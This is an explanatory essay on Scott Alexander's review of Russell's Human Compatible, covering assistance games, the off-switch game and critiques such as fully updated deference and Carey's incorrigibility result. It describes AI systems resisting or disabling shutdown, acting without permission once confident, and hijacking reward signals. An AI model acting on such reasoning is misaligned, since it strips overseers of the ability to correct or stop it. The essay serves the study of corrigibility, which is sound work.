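# Scott Alexander's 2020 Review of Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

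## What did the review say about the book, and how did it compare it with earlier warnings?

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a book for general readers by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Viking published it in October 2019. Russell is best known for writing, with Peter Norvig, the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In *Human Compatible*, he warns that people could lose control of very capable machines and proposes a different way of building them.

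Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, reviewed *Human Compatible* on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 January 2020. He had written about AI risk for years, and many of his readers already knew the arguments. The first four parts of the review cover the book's importance and tone, Russell's answers to skeptics, his technical proposal, and his chapter on the misuse of present-day AI. The fifth is a short reflection that ends by recommending the book to both the general public and the blog's regular readers.

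Russell worries about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people across nearly all tasks, and about what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He explained the problem on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). A friend asked to fetch coffee knows not to kill for it or walk 300 miles across a desert, but a standard-model machine takes the coffee as its sole purpose in life. While machines are stupid, people can reset them and correct the objective. Once machines are more intelligent than people, Russell said, a wrong objective sets up something like a chess match between humanity and the machine, which humanity would lose. He wants machines that are unsure what people want and therefore have a reason to ask.

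### A warning that sounds normal

Alexander's main judgment is that the book matters as an "artifact", apart from its contents, because it is "crystallized proof" that top scientists now consider AI safety worth writing a book about. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had filled that role before, but Bostrom is a philosopher. Russell's book was newer and came from someone inside the field.

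This mattered to Alexander because he had argued about it before. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post on the same blog, he recalled that people had first told him only internet crackpots worried about AI. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke up, people told him that real AI researchers weren't worried. He replied with a list of eminent researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers. The list began with Russell and included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning. The blog's regular readers had therefore seen the evidence five years earlier in scattered quotations, and Russell's book gave them something to hand to a doubter. But the book is weak proof of what "top scientists" think, since one author can only establish his own opinion, however distinguished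 he is.

The two books differ greatly in tone. Bostrom asked readers to take outrageous scenarios seriously, such as an AI that destroys humanity so that nobody can turn it off, or one that freezes everybody because freezing does not count as killing. *Human Compatible* struck Alexander as "a bizarrely normal, respectable book" that his mother could read while nodding along. It still contains strange material, and Alexander found a line from the roboticist Hans Moravec about a cyberspace full of "unhuman superminds". But "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single agent in control of the world, does not appear in the index, and Russell's usual example of a superintelligent system is Robbie, a household robot who shops and books appointments for an owner called Harriet.

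Alexander puts the effect down to where Russell starts. He begins with things readers know, such as Facebook and self-driving cars, and shows systems doing what people told them to do instead of what people wanted. Then he says that far more capable systems will have the same fault. (The method also made Alexander nervous, because he thought some of the present-day alarms were overblown.)

Alexander adds that Russell claims less than Bostrom. In his summary, Russell doesn't rely on super-fast takeoffs or swarms of nanobots, and argues only that if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become smarter than people and "maybe we should worry about this". This is fair to the chapter on skeptics but too mild for the book as a whole. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an *IEEE Spectrum* article he adapted from that chapter, Russell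 wrote that success with AI in its current form "could well be catastrophic for the human race", and that the field must replace the standard model. That is a stronger claim, since a reader can accept that machines may one day outthink people and still doubt that a whole discipline has to change its foundations.

Russell himself compared his book with Bostrom's differently. He told the Future of Life Institute that *Superintelligence* is rewarding for readers who already understand AI, and that he wanted to teach other readers what intelligence is and how engineers have turned the idea into a technical discipline. He also said he was offering a solution to at least one of the big failure modes, whereas Bostrom's book is so good at showing how things can go wrong "that you almost despair". Alexander also noticed that Russell offered a solution, and was grateful for it.

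In the same interview, Russell said he was writing for AI researchers, the general public and people interested in policy. He wanted to tell researchers that the first phase of their field should perhaps end. He wanted to explain to the other two groups that AI is a collection of technologies with a common flaw, not a "magic juice that triples the value of your startup company". The interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested adding economists, sociologists and moral philosophers, whose help the problem needs, and Russell agreed. Alexander recommends the book to the public and to his own readers, but he says little about whether it would persuade working AI researchers, the audience Russell put first.

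### The chapter on skeptics

For Alexander, the highlight of the book as an artifact is chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great Debate", in which Russell surveys the reasons other experts have given for not worrying. Some of these appear in a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". Russell gives examples in the *Spectrum* article: calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, or machines have never killed millions of people and so never will. Alexander admires how Russell handles the better arguments by showing that they prove too much, which means applying the same reasoning to a case where it yields an absurd result. This technique is good at refuting bad reasons for calm, but it does not by itself supply a reason for alarm, and some of the replies are more successful than others.

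Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. This reply works because the dispute is about power, and the example shows that one species can hold power over another without beating it on every measure. Russell doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, and he himself calls comparing the Go program AlphaGo with Google's search engine "quite meaningless". The example doesn't show which abilities give control, or how soon machines might have them.

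Russell is less fair to AI100, a standing project that publishes expert reports on the state of AI. Its report *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* said that the "race of superhuman robots" familiar from films was nowhere in sight and probably not possible. Russell took this to mean that serious researchers were declaring human-level AI impossible, and compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had never believed in a cure. He has a good point that the report offered no evidence, and it is hard to imagine what could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. But the sentence is about film robots and includes the word "probably", so he is answering a stronger claim than the report made. His guess that the motive was tribalism does not rebut the claim.

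Most of the field seems to agree with Russell on the substance. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, assuming science continued without major disruption.

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers saw a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The principle is sound, since the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as when the danger comes, but the asteroid is a poor match for superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Russell's Human Compatible*, objected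 that nobody has sighted anything so definite. He argued that people know only that some "thing" will "interact" with them in some way, and that they will learn much more about it later. He compared Russell's warning to one about nuclear weapons in 1500, which would have come far too early for anybody to do much about it.

Russell gave a better answer to Ng just after the passage Alexander quotes. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are already investing heavily in more capable AI. Russell wrote that a closer analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what it would breathe there. This argument depends only on the fact that people are deliberately working towards more capable AI, not on knowing when it will arrive.

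The review's summary of why people cannot just switch off a dangerous machine is weaker than Russell's original argument. Alexander says that a truly malicious AI will hide its malice and prevent people from switching it off. Russell does not mention malice. His machine resists because it has a goal that people set for it, and it can work out that being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had said that machines will have no instinct of self-preservation unless people build one in. That is a strong objection to an argument based on malice, but it fails against Russell's because staying on is a useful step towards almost any goal. Alexander knew this, and later in the review he describes an AI that attacks people who try to deactivate it, because deactivation would mean fewer paperclips. Russell's argument applies only if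 the machine knows about the switch, plans ahead, is capable of interfering, and has the kind of fixed objective that Russell wants engineers to give up.

Alexander makes a stronger case than Russell against keeping an AI in a box, cut off from the world. Russell, as Alexander reports him, argues that a smart enough system would probably find some way to affect the world anyway. Alexander accepts this, but points out that Russell imagines thousands of AIs in use by practically everybody, for everything from driving to curating social media. Keeping all of those in boxes, he argues, would be like keeping electricity in a box. This argument is much harder to dispute because it assumes nothing about how cunning a superintelligence would be. It does not apply to the narrower proposal to isolate one new system while its makers test it.

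Alexander ends his account of the chapter with a passage that Russell quotes from Alexander's own *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. In it, "skeptics" think that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary aspects of the problem but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, and "believers" insist on the same two things in the opposite order. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) reprinted the passage on 24 May of that year. In the book, Russell names Alexander and says he had "summed it up brilliantly". Alexander jokes in the review, "I couldn't have put it better myself," but doesn't explain that the words are his, so a newcomer could easily take the passage for Russell's.

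Alexander's passage sits oddly at the end of Russell's chapter on how badly the skeptics reason. Alexander wrote it to show that there was hardly any controversy, since LeCun himself, when pressed, had agreed that people should think about the risk and design precautions. If the two camps want the same thing, it is hard to explain why Russell treats the skeptics so severely.

### What other reviewers objected to

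Hanson wrote that this line makes Russell sound as if he were asking for a few people to look into a problem, when he is really asking for something enormous. AI and its neighbouring disciplines would have to stop optimizing simple fixed objectives, as a GPS does when it minimizes travel time, and build systems that infer the preferences of all humans from everything humans have ever done. Russell had put superintelligence about eighty years off, and Hanson thought nobody could yet say how such distant systems would be organized. They might be many small services, none with a global reach. Engineers have almost always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures, and he saw no reason to do otherwise here.

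Hanson is right about the size of the request, since Russell told the Future of Life Institute that his aim was "to reorient the field of AI". The GPS example is weaker, because Russell is alarmed about machines whose scope of action becomes global. In a passage Hanson quotes, Russell says the standard model worked well while machines were stupid and had a limited scope.

The charge of being too early is harder to settle. Hanson advised gathering general resources and waiting. The history of Russell's proposal gives that advice some support, because the proposal rests on a technique for learning preferences from behaviour that his group had studied for some twenty years and that, he said, "wasn't invented for this purpose". But the advice depends on the danger being remote. Russell had warned that superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly if only a single breakthrough were missing, and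 the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed four years later expected machines to outperform people at every task in much less than eighty years.

*Physics Today* carried a friendlier review with the opposite complaint. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, praised the book's "practical and down-to-earth approach" and said it had one of the clearest explanations of AI's basic concepts, which supports what Alexander said about its tone. Dihal still disagreed with the book, thinking that too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of more pressing matters such as algorithmic injustice, and that humanity was more likely to wreck itself through global warming or a world war. Dihal had also noticed Alexander's line, and accepted that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but stressed "a few".

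The most hostile review appeared in *Nature*. In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, Leslie (2019) denied that Russell had made a second intelligent species believable and called his account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Leslie objected that Russell reduces intelligence to skill at achieving objectives, then offers examples of superintelligence in which Leslie could see no intelligence: a robot that roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child, and a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer.

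The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a similar objection, which Russell answers in chapter 6. Brooks held that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that it might understand them very well, but that they would be "none of its concern" because nothing in its objective refers to them. Similarly, making a self-driving car a better driver does not lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. If intelligence means skill in reaching goals, this answers the objection about the cat and the tumours. Leslie's deeper objection is to that definition, and readers who think intelligence includes knowing which goals are worth having will find little in the book to change their minds. They would still have to explain why a machine that was skilled at reaching goals but lacked this knowledge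 would be harmless.

### Talent or autobiography

Near the end of the review, Alexander wonders whether he has misread why the book seems so normal. He had come to the subject among transhumanists who start from the most extreme scenario and back down when it fails. He had marvelled at Russell's talent for reaching the same worry from ordinary ideas, but he suggests that Russell may be "just recounting his own intellectual journey".

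The review was also posted on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One commenter there, who had talked with Russell, replied that it was mostly this. The book's story also matched the commenter's own reasons for believing in the risk far better than the traditional futurist one.

Russell's account to the Future of Life Institute largely supports the commenter. He had worked on AI since high school, and the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which he describes as a little equivocal. Around 2013 it struck him that the field had defined its goal wrongly from the start, by calling a machine intelligent when its actions achieve its objectives. The book follows this route from inside the field. But the textbook's third edition, in 2010, had already given more room to the idea that people might lose control, which Russell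 credits to people outside the AI community, naming Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. His intellectual pedigree, which Alexander joked had "fewer crazy people" in it, therefore included some of the same people as that of the earlier warnings.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys are a better measure than a book of whether "top scientists" share Russell's concern. In 2023, Grace and colleagues presented his argument to their respondents, using a summary of a 2014 piece in which he argued that a highly capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. A majority thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today, which puts many of them closer to Hanson's view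 than to Russell's.

The same researchers gave a median probability of 5% to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55% blamed public concern about AI risk largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of the research.

Some researchers distrust the extinction figures. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in the survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, points out in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar answers. That is good evidence that the results weren't an accident of phrasing, but it doesn't answer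 van Erven's objection, since people can guess consistently.

A University College London survey gives a very different impression. It asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, while malicious use was the most common answer at 11%. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, and an open question captures only what comes to mind first.

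Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% said faster, but the questions differ too much to show whether researchers have changed their minds. The newer result does make the line that Russell borrowed from Alexander look dated, because in 2015 Alexander could treat opposition to a ban on AI research as something skeptics and believers agreed on.

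## How does Russell's proposal work, and how well did the review explain it?

The third part of Alexander's review covers chapters 7 and 8 of *Human Compatible*, where Russell sets out his alternative to the standard model. It has three principles, which he restates in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell defines behaviour very broadly, and in *If We Succeed* (2022) he counts commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even social structures as evidence of what people want.

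The review never lists the principles, but it explains the main idea well. The machine treats a command as a clue to what the person really wants, "a mysterious true goal which you can only ever estimate with some probability", rather than as the goal itself. But Alexander misleadingly describes the machine's goal as satisfying "my mysterious mind-state". Russell's preferences are about how the future goes, whereas a machine that only had to produce a state of mind could do so by drugging its owner.

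### From watching to helping

The proposal grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and the machine learns to behave in ways that earn a high total score. In IRL, the machine instead watches how somebody behaves and works out which reward function would explain it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, identifies two flaws in using IRL alone. The first is that a robot that adopted the reward function of the person it watched would try to get coffee for itself every morning. Designers can fix this easily by giving the robot the goal of maximizing the person's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, but making coffee efficiently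 is a poor way to teach someone to make it. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and pointed out the spare coffee, and if the robot asked what the buttons do.

To allow for teaching and asking, the paper describes a game between a person and a machine. The original name was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which the review uses, and Russell now calls it an assistance game. It goes like this:

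1. Chance picks the person's reward function from a set of possibilities. The person knows which one it is. The machine knows only the prior, meaning the probability of each possibility before any evidence comes in.
2. The person and the machine both see the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and the person's reward function.
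4. Each sees what the other did, the machine updates its beliefs about the reward function, and the next turn begins.

Because the person and the machine share the same reward, the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, and nobody has to program either as a separate goal.

The paper has its own paperclip example, much tamer than the famous one. A person wants paperclips and staples in some proportion that the machine doesn't know. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the machine can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples and the machine infers from this that θ is below one third, its average estimate of θ is one sixth. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 to the person and 50 of each item are worth only 50, so the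 machine makes the staples.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly better. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a machine that took this choice at face value would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each as a signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach. They also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 reward functions, and the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

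Alexander's first example fits this game fairly closely. He tells an AI, "Make paperclips!" Its general knowledge of the world is the prior, and his command is the human action that changes its beliefs. It now thinks he probably wants it to turn a metal rod into paperclips, with a small chance that he wants it to turn the whole world into paperclips. Alexander says it will ask before proceeding.

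In the model, though, the machine asks only if the answer is worth more than the trouble of getting it. If it is nearly sure about the rod, and using up a rod does little harm, it may start work without asking. It has a much stronger reason to ask before converting the world, because a mistake would do enormous harm. The example also leaves out the main thing the 2016 paper added to IRL, which is that the person in the game chooses actions in order to teach the machine. Alexander's human only gives an order and later objects.

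### The off switch

In Alexander's second example, the AI starts turning his dog into paperclips. He shouts and lunges to turn it off. The AI takes this as evidence that its plan is bad for him, so it stays still, "happy to be turned off".

The argument behind this comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), another paper Russell co-wrote. The machine has a plan worth *u* to a person. The person knows whether *u* is good or bad, but the machine doesn't. The machine can act without permission, which yields *u*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the plan and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead, for *u*, or switches it off, for 0.

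Suppose the machine thinks that *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Machine's choice | Result if the plan is good | Result if the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time | +9 | −2 | 4.6 |

Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 6 because the person keeps the good plan and blocks the bad one. Even if the machine assigns a probability of 0.99 to the plan being good, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The person's decision provides information about the plan,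 and a machine that has the same goals as the person has no reason to refuse it, since waiting for it loses nothing.

A person who makes mistakes changes the result. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is still the best option in the table, at 4.6. But suppose the machine becomes more confident, and call its probability that the plan is good *p*. Waiting is then worth 11*p* − 2 and acting is worth 30*p* − 20. The two are equal when *p* is 18/19, or about 0.947. Above that, the machine expects the person to do more harm by blocking good plans than good by blocking bad ones, and it acts without permission. (Below about 0.18, it switches itself off without asking.)

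The paper uses a more forgiving model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If such a person wrongly blocks the +10 plan 10% of the time, they will let the −20 plan through only about 1.2% of the time, which raises the limit only slightly, to about 0.952. The result doesn't depend on a particular model of error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the machine's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirmed that a machine dealing with an imperfect person will defer only if it is uncertain.

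A machine should sometimes ignore the person. The off-switch paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch. But a machine might wrongly treat an adult like the toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident machine is hard to correct. They also concluded that an underconfident machine is ineffective, so designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

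The person also has to know enough about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a perfectly rational person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is for. Code that matches the system is worth +3 if both are old and +5 if both are new. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, for −1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer, for −5. All four combinations are equally likely.

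If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person never makes a mistake. Telling the person more doesn't always help, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which a better-informed person gives the machine a reason to defer less. This seriously limits the original result, since a superintelligent machine would probably know a great deal that its owner didn't.

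They also point out that the original result holds only if nothing is lost by asking for human feedback. In the case where the machine is 99% confident, waiting gains only 0.2, so even a small loss from interrupting the person would make it go ahead.

Alexander says the AI would be "happy to be turned off" but leaves out the conditions for this. The machine must be uncertain whether its plan is good, and the person must be reliable enough, given how confident the machine is. The person must also know what matters about the plan, and asking must have little or no downside. Alexander writes that the lunge shows the AI that continuing "must be decreasing its utility", but this follows only if the person cannot be wrong. The game also covers a single decision that the machine puts to the person before acting, whereas Alexander's AI has already started on the dog. He warns readers that he has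 skipped "a lot of controversial math" and directs them to two critical discussions. That is fair for a book review, but the missing conditions determine whether the machine lets anyone switch it off.

### Wireheading

Alexander then says that Russell's approach "also solves the wireheading problem", in which a machine seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing its task. He imagines a robot whose reward is hearing him say "Thank you". A weak robot has to take out the trash to earn it, but a strong one can hold him at gunpoint and make him say it a million times. Under Russell's approach, the words are only evidence that the robot has done what he wanted, so the robot gains nothing by forcing him to say them.

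Alexander describes Russell's reasoning about reward signals accurately. In his 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell argued that reward signals are human actions that carry information about the actual rewards, and that a machine that hijacks the signal loses this information. Suppose Alexander says "Thank you" 90% of the time when the robot has done the job and 10% of the time when it hasn't. Hearing it then multiplies the odds that the robot did the job by nine. At gunpoint he would say it either way, so the robot would learn nothing from hearing it.

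But "solves" is too strong. The robot will still count a forced "Thank you" as a success unless its rule for interpreting thanks treats those given under threat as worthless evidence. Designers also have to build a machine that pursues the hidden reward, rather than one that has learned only to collect the signal. The approach also doesn't rule out every kind of tampering. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a machine in an assistance game can have reasons to interfere with what the person sees if neither of them sees everything.

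### Lava

Alexander doesn't discuss *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), although it comes closest to his idea of treating a command as evidence. The paper, which Russell also co-authored, gives the example of an engineer called Alice who writes a reward function for a robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function has no sensible value for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through the lava.

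Their robot instead infers which true goals would have led Alice to write this function for the places she had in mind, assuming she probably chose one that worked well there. Those places had no lava, so a goal that punishes lava heavily and a goal that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour. Alice's function therefore gives the robot no evidence about which goal is right, and it treats them as equally likely.

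That knowledge doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, the average is 0, and a short cut through the lava looks fine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore added risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples possible reward functions and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. In simulated grid worlds, robots that used both methods avoided lava much better than robots that took the reward literally, even when their sensors had no category for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known terrain type. The literal robot did so when the classifier mistook lava for the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a reward function that fitted the behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about it.

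A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid a giant pot of gold if it has never seen one before. The paper suggests that robots should ask the designer in such cases, as Alexander's paperclip AI does. His explanation makes it sound as if uncertainty alone makes a machine cautious, but the lava example shows that caution also depends on how the machine plans.

### Where the first guesses come from

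Alexander explains only one technical difficulty, the choice of prior. In an example he takes from Russell, a robot has excellent evidence that somebody values paperclips at 80 cents, but the person values them at 80 cents only on weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence will lead it there. But if it considers every possibility, Alexander says, it will learn only what this person wants at 12:08 AM on January 14th while standing in her bedroom.

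He is right about the robot that never considered the possibility. Updating multiplies the prior probability by a number that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero. The other half of the dilemma is less serious than he suggests, because a robot can consider complicated possibilities while giving them less weight. Suppose it gives the weekday pattern a probability of only 1% and the simple 80-cent rule 99%. It then sees the person refuse paperclips at 50 cents on a weekday, which happens 95% of the time under the weekday pattern and 5% of the time under the simple rule. The probability of the weekday pattern rises to about 78% after two such refusals and nearly 99% after three.

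Russell's answer in the book is roughly that the machine should never give any possibility a probability of zero. It should start with fairly simple hypotheses and expand the set when they explain the evidence badly. Alexander quotes him as saying that there is "no working example" of this but that the general idea fits current thinking about machine learning, which Alexander finds "half-meaningless and half-reassuring". That reaction seems fair, because the answer shows that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but leaves open how to search such a huge set of hypotheses in a reasonable time.

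The review doesn't mention that even a good prior can fail if the machine misunderstands how people's actions relate to their preferences. Russell's example is a machine watching a game of chess. If it assumes that both players are perfectly rational, it may conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Watching more games would only strengthen the mistake. To avoid it, the machine needs a realistic model of human thinking, and nobody has a complete one.

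Russell is open about these limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says the proof that such a robot benefits people holds only under certain assumptions about the robot's prior. In *CHAI Progress Report* (2022), which covers his research centre's work, he describes the new model as still in the first phase of development.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book in January 2020, found Russell "fairly convincing" that machines following the three principles would be relatively safe. His more basic doubt was whether anyone could build them soon enough to compete with other kinds. Researchers know how to give a machine a goal by showing it many correct examples or by defining an easily measured reward. They don't know how to give it a goal that depends on ideas like "human" or "preference" before it has learned what those are. If they use its early predictions about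 preferences as a stand-in, the machine may hold on to a wrong one. McCluskey imagined a naive AI that predicts King Midas will enjoy turning everything to gold, adopts this as its objective and then resists learning that he regrets it.

Researchers have since made progress on the mathematics. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argued that assistance games had been neglected because it is hard to make decisions under uncertainty about rewards and because the games require a model of how people respond to a machine. It showed that computers can still solve complex assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) found efficient methods for a version in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly. Neither result removes McCluskey's doubt, because an assistance game starts with a set of possible reward functions, and somebody still has to describe human preferences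 in a form a machine can use.

Modern AI systems learn a great deal about people from text before anyone trains them as assistants, which makes one part of his worry less pressing. But developers usually then train them on human feedback, which teaches them to maximize people's approval, the signal that Russell wanted machines to treat only as evidence. McCluskey guessed that Russell's rules had "something like a 5% or 10% chance" of being a good solution to AI risk. He gave no calculation, and he still thought the rules promising enough to deserve a fair amount of research.

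## Would such a machine still accept correction once it had learned more?

Alexander's 2020 review mentions the critics of Russell's proposal in only one sentence. There, Alexander refers technical readers to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and to the *Alignment Newsletter*, where Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, had summarized and answered the main objections. The objections concern the claim that a machine unsure of its goal will allow itself to be turned off.

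### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky asks what happens once the machine has finished learning. Suppose it is considering three possible goals, believes that people know which one is right, and starts pursuing the first. People move towards the off switch, so it infers that the first goal is wrong. It could guess between the other two, or let people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves. If the goals are very different and people are fairly competent, being switched off is better than guessing.

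But the machine could keep running, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is much more capable than they are, it will expect to do this better than they would. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. It can predict this, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off now, before it has learned anything. This is called the problem of fully updated deference.

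Uncertainty that never goes away doesn't keep the machine open to correction. If no observation could settle which goal is right, the machine will weight each goal by its probability and act on the average, just as if it had a fixed goal. Making people's behaviour uninformative doesn't help either, because a machine that can learn nothing from people has no reason to defer to them.

Yudkowsky accepts that if somebody could write a prior that reliably led to what people really want, they could build the machine and let it run without needing to correct it, but he thinks nobody knows how to write one. People need an off switch in case the designers got the prior wrong, but a machine with the wrong prior would resist both the switch and any attempt to edit the rule it learns by.

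Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who invented the off-switch game, warned of this problem in the conclusion to their paper. In their model, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Garber and colleagues later proved a related result for their one-step game. If the machine observes everything the person observes, or the person can tell it everything, the pair can do as well as possible without the machine ever waiting for approval.

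### A machine with a faulty reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that may contain a programming mistake from the start. The machine chooses between a safe route, worth 1, and a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 depending on which of two equally likely hidden preferences the person has. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the machine values the −50 outcome at +54.

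The faulty machine always takes the risky route, because both values it assigns to that route, 2 and 54, are higher than 1. Learning more about the person makes no difference. In 5% of games the machine is faulty and the person has the preference that makes the risky route disastrous, and these games lower the average result by 2.5. The other 95% are worth at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the person orders.

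Carey then put an off switch partway along the risky route. The faulty machine ignored it because it calculated that carrying on would bring a gain. Next he hard-coded the machine to obey a shutdown order. The person could now order the safe route and shut the machine down if it went the other way. This strategy is worth 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But the hard-coding worked only while the machine had no way around the switch. Rewarding the machine for shutting down didn't solve the problem. A large reward made even a sound machine switch itself off. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have earned worked if avoiding the switch meant a small loss, but failed if avoiding it brought a small gain.

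Carey points out that a wrong prior can do as much damage as a cruder error such as a flipped sign. The proofs that a machine will defer assume that it draws correct conclusions about what people want, but people most need a shutdown button when something has gone wrong inside the machine. Russell's natural reply is that the machine should also be uncertain about its own reward function. Carey answers that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute, and that the shortcuts programmers would use instead could also contain mistakes.

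### Shah's replies

Shah agreed that a machine with wrong beliefs about the reward would quite likely ignore a shutdown order. But he thought both objections depended on such an error. By the time a machine with correct beliefs had nothing left to learn, it would know that people don't like to be killed and do like to be happy, so it should act well. The critics therefore have to claim that nobody can write even a reasonable prior, which Shah called "quite a strong claim".

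His own complaint about the off-switch game was that it ends too soon, because in reality a machine that stays on can keep learning. If it is fairly sure that doing nothing is safe, it might disable the switch, do nothing, and watch until it understands why the person wanted it off. Shah thought this was "hardly a catastrophic outcome", and that really bad results would come only if the machine became confident in the wrong reward. He is probably right about a machine that does nothing, but the person has still lost the switch and has to trust the machine's judgment about when to start acting again.

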